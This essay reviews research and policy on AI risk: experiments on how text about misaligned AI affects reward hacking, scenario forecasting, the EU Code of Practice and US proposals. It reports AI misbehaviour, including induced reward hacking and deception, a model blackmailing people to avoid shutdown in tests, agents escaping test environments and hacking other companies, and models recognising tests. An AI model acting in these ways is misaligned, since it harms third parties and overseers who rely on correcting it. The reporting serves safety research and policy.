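One example is the experiment at the centre of their empirical argument. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, studied models at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Claude as a habitual reward hacker and another describing it as a model that never cheats. Neither set contained examples of cheating. They further trained pretrained models on one set or the other,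 then gave them tasks where cheating was tempting. In the largest model, documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents about a Claude that never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. Most of the change came within about 59 million tokens (the word fragments that models read).

Alexander and his colleagues say this should not worry people who write about AI. The researchers had trained the models on a concentrated set of documents after pretraining, which has a stronger effect than the same text scattered across the internet. Ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect.

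Hu and colleagues agree with both points, but their results are less reassuring than the team's summary. Realistic post-training removed the increase in the worst behaviours, except that one method left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every method, though some may be noise. Some models also still tended to match their political answers to the user's views. In another test, post-training suppressed reasoning about reward in all the models without fully removing the tendency. When the researchers began to reward cheating, this reasoning returned much more strongly in the models trained on text about a cheating Claude.

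The team also gives four practical reasons to keep writing even if the effect is real. One more story adds very little to the text that shapes a model. If experiments revealed a problem, companies could filter their data, which is easier than getting everyone to stop discussing AI risk. The same effect should also allow good stories to make AI better. Finally, nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on odd details of its training text. The team compares this to riding in a self-driving car that picks its destination from everything humans have written, and begging people never to mention Death Valley.

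### What later experiments found

A commenter on Turner's post had called for a test that scattered stories of doom through ordinary pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in the text about AI in their pretraining data. Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, taken from a passage in AI 2027, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

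| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, topics in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for Turner's worry, because removing what people had already written about AI made the model choose better. The third row supports the team's claim about drops in the ocean. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, articles and papers about misaligned AI, or 110,000 texts of 50,000 tokens each. This raised misaligned choices by six points on the topics those documents covered and had no effect on the others. A famous scenario also inspires other writing, which adds to its influence, but it would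 have to inspire an enormous amount to matter on this scale.

Post-training did not erase the differences. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. But the model pretrained on extra stories about misaligned AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model whose pretraining data included it. If so, asking people to stop writing about misaligned AI could backfire.

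These models were small and answered two-option questions about deception and power-seeking, whereas their safety training dealt mainly with toxic content and misuse. They also had none of the problem-solving training that the July post had emphasised. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added that training. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good documents and another on the same amount of their bad documents, and left a third without either. All three then went through reasoning training but no safety training.

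The good documents still helped and the bad ones hurt on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though less than before. In more realistic conversations, the two sets had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, mattered more than the documents. This supports the team's view of post-training, although OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that adding them earlier might work better.

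Anthropic's experience with Claude 4, the team's main example of successful post-training, suggests the opposite. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs of a fictional test, in some cases to avoid being shut down. The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes this largely to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to use tools, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be expected to act. A reader had made this argument in a comment on the July post, saying that a model far outside the situations covered by post-training falls back on characters from pretraining.

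Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, models trained on the documents kept their advantage through further reinforcement learning, though that training also targeted harmlessness. The researchers think Claude most likely picked up its bad expectations from science fiction. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reported that Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The experiments do not establish this, because nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction, and good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Post-training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in similar tests.

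Other experiments suggest that the team was wrong to treat pretraining and post-training as rivals for influence, because what a model has read affects what it learns from later rewards. In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), models that learned to cheat on tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Adding one line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining had taught the models to associate cheating with bad character. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical fine-tuning can produce different values depending on which documents a model read beforehand.

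Early training data may also matter more in larger models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short reflections on values into pretraining documents, either from the start or only near the end. Starting early led to fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas. The advantage was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 in one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Tice and colleagues had found little benefit from starting early. Neither group used the heavy reinforcement learning that commercial models receive, so their results do not show whether the advantage would last through it.

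The July post was therefore too confident that post-training would override what models read, but its practical arguments hold up well. Filtering helped, though adding good examples helped far more. A company can generate billions of tokens of such examples, far more than worried writers could remove by staying silent. Alexander had suggested adding good examples as a joke. In October 2025, *ACX Grants Results 2025* announced his $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand novels in which AI goes well. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that the AI-written books retell old plots, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Tice and colleagues used stories from his team in some of their experiments.

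The argument about Death Valley also holds. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods alone are not enough to align a model, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code looked much better on standard tests after further training, but still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task.

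### What a detailed scenario adds

Even if AI 2027 does no harm as training data, it could still mislead its human readers. The case for writing it as a story is that a scenario, unlike a probability of disaster, describes who does what and in which order, so readers can identify the step they find implausible.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to the AI 2027 scenario on 10 July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*. In the scenario's "race" ending, cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. In mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently and then kill almost everyone within hours. Buterin objects that the attacker has superhuman tools while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can fit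 buildings with air filters and sensors.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3 and stronger immune systems by 1.5, which multiply to 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring the number down to about one or below, where outbreaks stop growing. An engineered disease could be more contagious than measles. But constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would make an attack hard to hide, and Buterin thinks a substantial chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds great power. He also expects defenders to gain in computer security, because developers with an excellent bug-finding AI can fix their code before releasing it.

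Buterin's defences work only if Consensus-1 does not already control local security forces, cannot hack everyone's defences at once and cannot persuade people that they need none. In the scenario, it controls the world before it attacks, so the disagreement is about whether one AI could get that far ahead. Buterin wants to prevent this by spreading AI capabilities widely, and considers a race to build one dominant, well-behaved AI dangerous. His plan still needs alignment, which he also supports, because the defenders' AIs must be loyal to them. But his objection exposes a gap in the story, which he could find because the scenario gave dates for both the cures and the weapons.

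Each event added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. Ten independent events that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all happening. People tend to overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. In comments on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year left, maybe two. Kokotajlo replied that the team had never been that confident. The reader answered that many others had the same impression and suggested putting a tracker of the current forecast on the front page. Kokotajlo was right about what the team had published, but a scenario with a year in its title was bound to leave that impression.

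### Testing policies against scenarios

In October 2025, after the three summer posts, the AI Futures Project proposed another use for scenarios in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The team argued that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether governments and companies are still acting in their own interests. The team compares this to planning an invasion, where generals need to say which troops land where and how the enemy might respond.

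The method is good at exposing plans that stop too early. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China. It could then sabotage Chinese projects, share the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, but a plan to "win the race" leaves that choice open. The team also found that its own plan, a US–China agreement to pause development, relied on technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology. This work led to its 2026 policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

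The choice of scenario can decide whether a policy looks effective. The team argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would achieve little in AI 2027, where the leading company must either keep using a possibly misaligned AI or lose its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. It accepts that liability could work much better in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. A commenter noted that scenarios assume someone has the authority to order and enforce a pause, which may be the hardest part of the plan.

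The team's answer is to write many scenarios and look for policies that work in most of them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations on the day Buterin's response appeared, had already taken this approach, with five futures ranging from stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five. Readers are less likely to mistake a set of contrasting futures for a prediction, but a policy's value still depends on how likely each future is, because a policy aimed at an intelligence explosion will look useless in a future where progress stalls. For smaller policies, the team suggests writing a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to contrive events to make it work.

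## The EU Code of Practice and the US AI Action Plan

On 22 September 2025, in the last of the summer's three posts on the AI Futures Project blog, Miles Kodama assessed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission had published the Code on 10 July to show companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024. Kodama considered the Code a win for humanity, but expected it to lose most of its force when AI became most dangerous.

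Kodama's first recommendation to AGI companies is to stop racing each other. If they won't, he wants them to plan ahead and keep governments informed. In AI 2027, the leading company may have only weeks to choose between relying on a possibly misaligned AI and risking its lead over China. Kodama thinks a company will decide better if it has already settled which risks it will accept and what evidence of alignment it needs. He also thinks a plan written now will be fairer, because no company yet knows which rules would favour it.

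Governments need information about AI capabilities because no single company can impose rules on its rivals or negotiate with China. Officials who have watched those capabilities grow will probably respond better than a president who first hears of the problem in an emergency.

Companies had already promised some of this. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the precautions each one triggers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own. These policies are voluntary, and Kodama notes that Anthropic had already retreated from one of its original commitments.

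### What the Code requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the part that matters most for AGI. The Code is voluntary and creates no new obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. Kodama calls its requirements "legally enforceable", which is true only indirectly, because the binding duties are in the AI Act. The Act requires makers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

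Following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance. CSET writes that regulators will presume a company that follows the Code is obeying the law, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the regulator another way. Among the leading American companies, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

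The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue that the model is behind the frontier. Kodama notes that a training run of this size costs at least millions of dollars, so the rule spares academics and small startups. The chairs of the drafting groups had expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider capabilities as well.

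A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to Kodama, no company policy then in force covered all four. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, works out how the harm could happen and estimates its likelihood and severity. It also sets measurable capability levels and forecasts when its models will pass the next one. Kodama says the forecasts must be quantitative, but a range of dates is enough if the company explains its assumptions.

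Outside experts must also test the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed this because companies had been judging the safety of their own models. Kodama leaves out two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator if the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified, but in that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

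The company must make particular people and bodies responsible for risk. One recognised way to comply is to appoint an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development, and to have a board committee oversee the process. Kodama writes that these people must have some independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly, but the Code includes those incentives only as an example of a "healthy risk culture". This makes them harder to enforce, and Kodama doubted that regulators could check them from outside.

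For every new frontier model, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report contains the test results, the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the security measures and the instructions that govern the model's behaviour. It is due by the time of release. A company may take up to 15 more business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must still promptly send an interim report justifying the release. Kodama thought the rule was looser, giving companies three weeks after release, and he liked the delay because it would save safety teams from rushing.

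The security rules require protection against insiders and against outside attackers without state backing. The Code describes the outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The insiders include the model, which might try to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work.

The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Kodama values these reports because authorities might otherwise never hear of an AI that had escaped and was copying itself.

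He also hopes the Code will become stricter over time, because it requires frameworks, tests and risk estimates to be "at least state-of-the-art". He takes this to mean roughly as good as other companies' practice, so that when one company improves, the rest must too. The Code's glossary sets a higher standard, defining "best practice" as the methods that companies accept as best and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A university laboratory could therefore raise the standard too. The requirement to keep improving applies more clearly to measuring risk than to reducing it. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, although the Code's introduction says companies will often need to do more.

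### When the best models stay inside the company

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue or keep its models off the European market. Kodama expects both threats to weaken as AGI approaches. Larger models will cost much more to run without being much better at everyday tasks, and chips used to serve customers can't be used for the company's own research. Kodama therefore expects companies to release fewer models and send fewer reports to the Commission. A company that has staked everything on AGI might refuse to pay a fine, claim that national security exempts it, or leave Europe, which had less than 7% of the world's AI computing power.

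Kodama thinks much of the preparation would survive. He argues that companies would have no reason to throw away their risk analyses and would rely more on their safety teams as their models became more frightening. In an emergency, the US government could ask for the existing documents. He is probably right about the documents, but a report on last year's public model would reveal little about a newer secret one. His argument that companies would keep their safety habits is weaker, because he also expects competition to change what companies want, and Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitment shows that this can happen.

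The post lists four shortcomings of the Code. It is not American law, and only the companies' home governments are likely to have enough power over them later. It gives officials little information about internal deployment, which is a company's use of unreleased models for its own work. It does too little for whistleblowers. It also does not require companies to publish their full frameworks and reports.

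The Code requires somewhat more on internal use than Kodama suggests. A company must describe how it uses a reported model to develop other models, and outline its development plans for the next six months, including any help from AI. It also promises not to develop or use a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the report that would let officials check this is due only when the company puts a model on the market. Kodama's claim that employees get no new protection is also slightly too strong, since the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The chairs still thought existing protections too limited and asked for a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

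American states soon dealt with some of these problems. Kodama had praised California's SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a week after the post. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must also give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the Code does not require. In November 2025, METR (2025) included "Internal use risk reports" in its template for company frameworks.

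New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The states have more direct power over the companies than the EU does, but their fines are much smaller. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualised figure at the end of 2025.

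The EU's rules became enforceable in August 2026 for new models, while existing models have until 2027. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

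The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the AI Act did not cover such testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Kodama had mentioned a research exemption, but only as a relief for academics. The Code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release, but it cannot extend the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the EU never had the power over unreleased models that Kodama expected it to lose. In California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. Whether OpenAI had released the model should matter much less under that law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

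Kodama's prediction about releases had only partly come true by December 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released new flagship models in November, so reports should still have been reaching Brussels. But Axios reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic had far stronger models internally, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. At the end of November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. So there is a gap between public and internal models, but safety seems to be a bigger cause of it than Kodama expected.

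### The US AI Action Plan

Kodama wanted Washington to pass a federal law modelled on the best parts of the Code. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, had instead told agencies to find and remove rules that hold back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. States with burdensome rules could lose money, although the plan said it would not interfere with "prudent" laws.

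The plan did take some frontier risks seriously. It called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to work with developers on testing models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It acknowledged that researchers have a poor understanding of how frontier models work, and proposed a programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

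The US AI Action Plan aimed to win the AI race against China. It called for the United States to export its AI technology to allies, tighten controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. It also called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and security weaknesses.

The AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists no post on the Action Plan. The plan can be compared with the priorities that the project published on 28 June, less than four weeks before the plan.

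| Priority of 28 June 2025 | Closest part of the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose internal capabilities and how much AI speeds up their research | Testing in partnership with CAISI, but no duty to disclose |
| Companies publish detailed arguments that their AI is safe, and stop if these are too weak | No equivalent |
| Alignment research becomes a top priority | A research programme on interpretability, control and robustness |
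| Nobody can use AGI to seize power; companies log all queries and publish the model's instructions | No equivalent |
| The US and China coordinate, with inspectors and checks built into chips | Export controls, with possible location checks on chips |

The two lists overlap on research and testing, but differ on whether companies should have to slow down. They also include similar technology for different purposes. For example, a chip that reports its location can help enforce an export ban, but could also help two countries verify a treaty.

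Federal policy has since moved towards reviewing models before release. In 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, an executive order required several agencies to design a framework for such reviews. A White House official said the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the government had not published the text.

### The team's later proposals for the United States

In December 2025, the blog published a guest post by Nick Marsh, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Most of the team tentatively agreed with the post, but it was not an official position. Marsh argued that the US government should learn more about AGI and prepare to coordinate with China. To learn more, he proposed a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The committee would have the power to summon company leaders and obtain confidential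 information.

Marsh wanted the government to record where all advanced AI chips are and who owns them. He also proposed developing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep earning money during a pause in training, which would give them less reason to fight it. He wanted to start early because each year there are more chips to find and China depends less on foreign suppliers.

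He was unsure whether export controls would help. Weakening China's position gives it more reason to accept a deal, but it may also convince the United States that it doesn't need one. Controls also encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to count.

The AI Futures Project worked out such a deal in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander contributed some of the writing but is not a co-author. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that the two countries control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.

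The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. If they became 67 times as efficient, the hidden chips could do as much as the country's entire stock could at the start. Alexander accepts that the deal cannot last forever, because treaties break down and better technology would eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few scattered machines.

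Under the agreement, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use AIs of that level to work on alignment. At this stage they rely for safety mainly on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres and monitoring them. This is close to the approach Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but the team thinks it would fail against a superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and growth remains very fast during the slowdown.

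The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests. It can therefore test whether China would accept a deal and whether the deal would last, but not whether an American president would propose one.

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee and asked for more immediate steps. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* begins its recommendations with transparency, as Kodama's post did. He told the senators that OpenAI had experienced several incidents with rogue groups of agents but had let METR investigate only one, for six days at OpenAI's premises. He expected misalignment to become harder to detect because models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they may soon be able to hack the records of what they did.

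His second recommendation was to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested reducing that share to something like 10%. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices or support safety research. If the policy worked, he said, progress towards automated research at both companies would visibly slow. Enforcing it would be difficult without the transparency he also wanted. Officials would have to distinguish work that makes models safer from work that makes them more capable, and the same experiment can do both.

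His five-minute statement did not explain how the United States could impose such a limit without an agreement with China, the problem Plan A was written to solve. Liu reported that the senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making companies pay for the damage their AI causes. The AI Futures Project had already argued that liability would achieve little in a close race with China.
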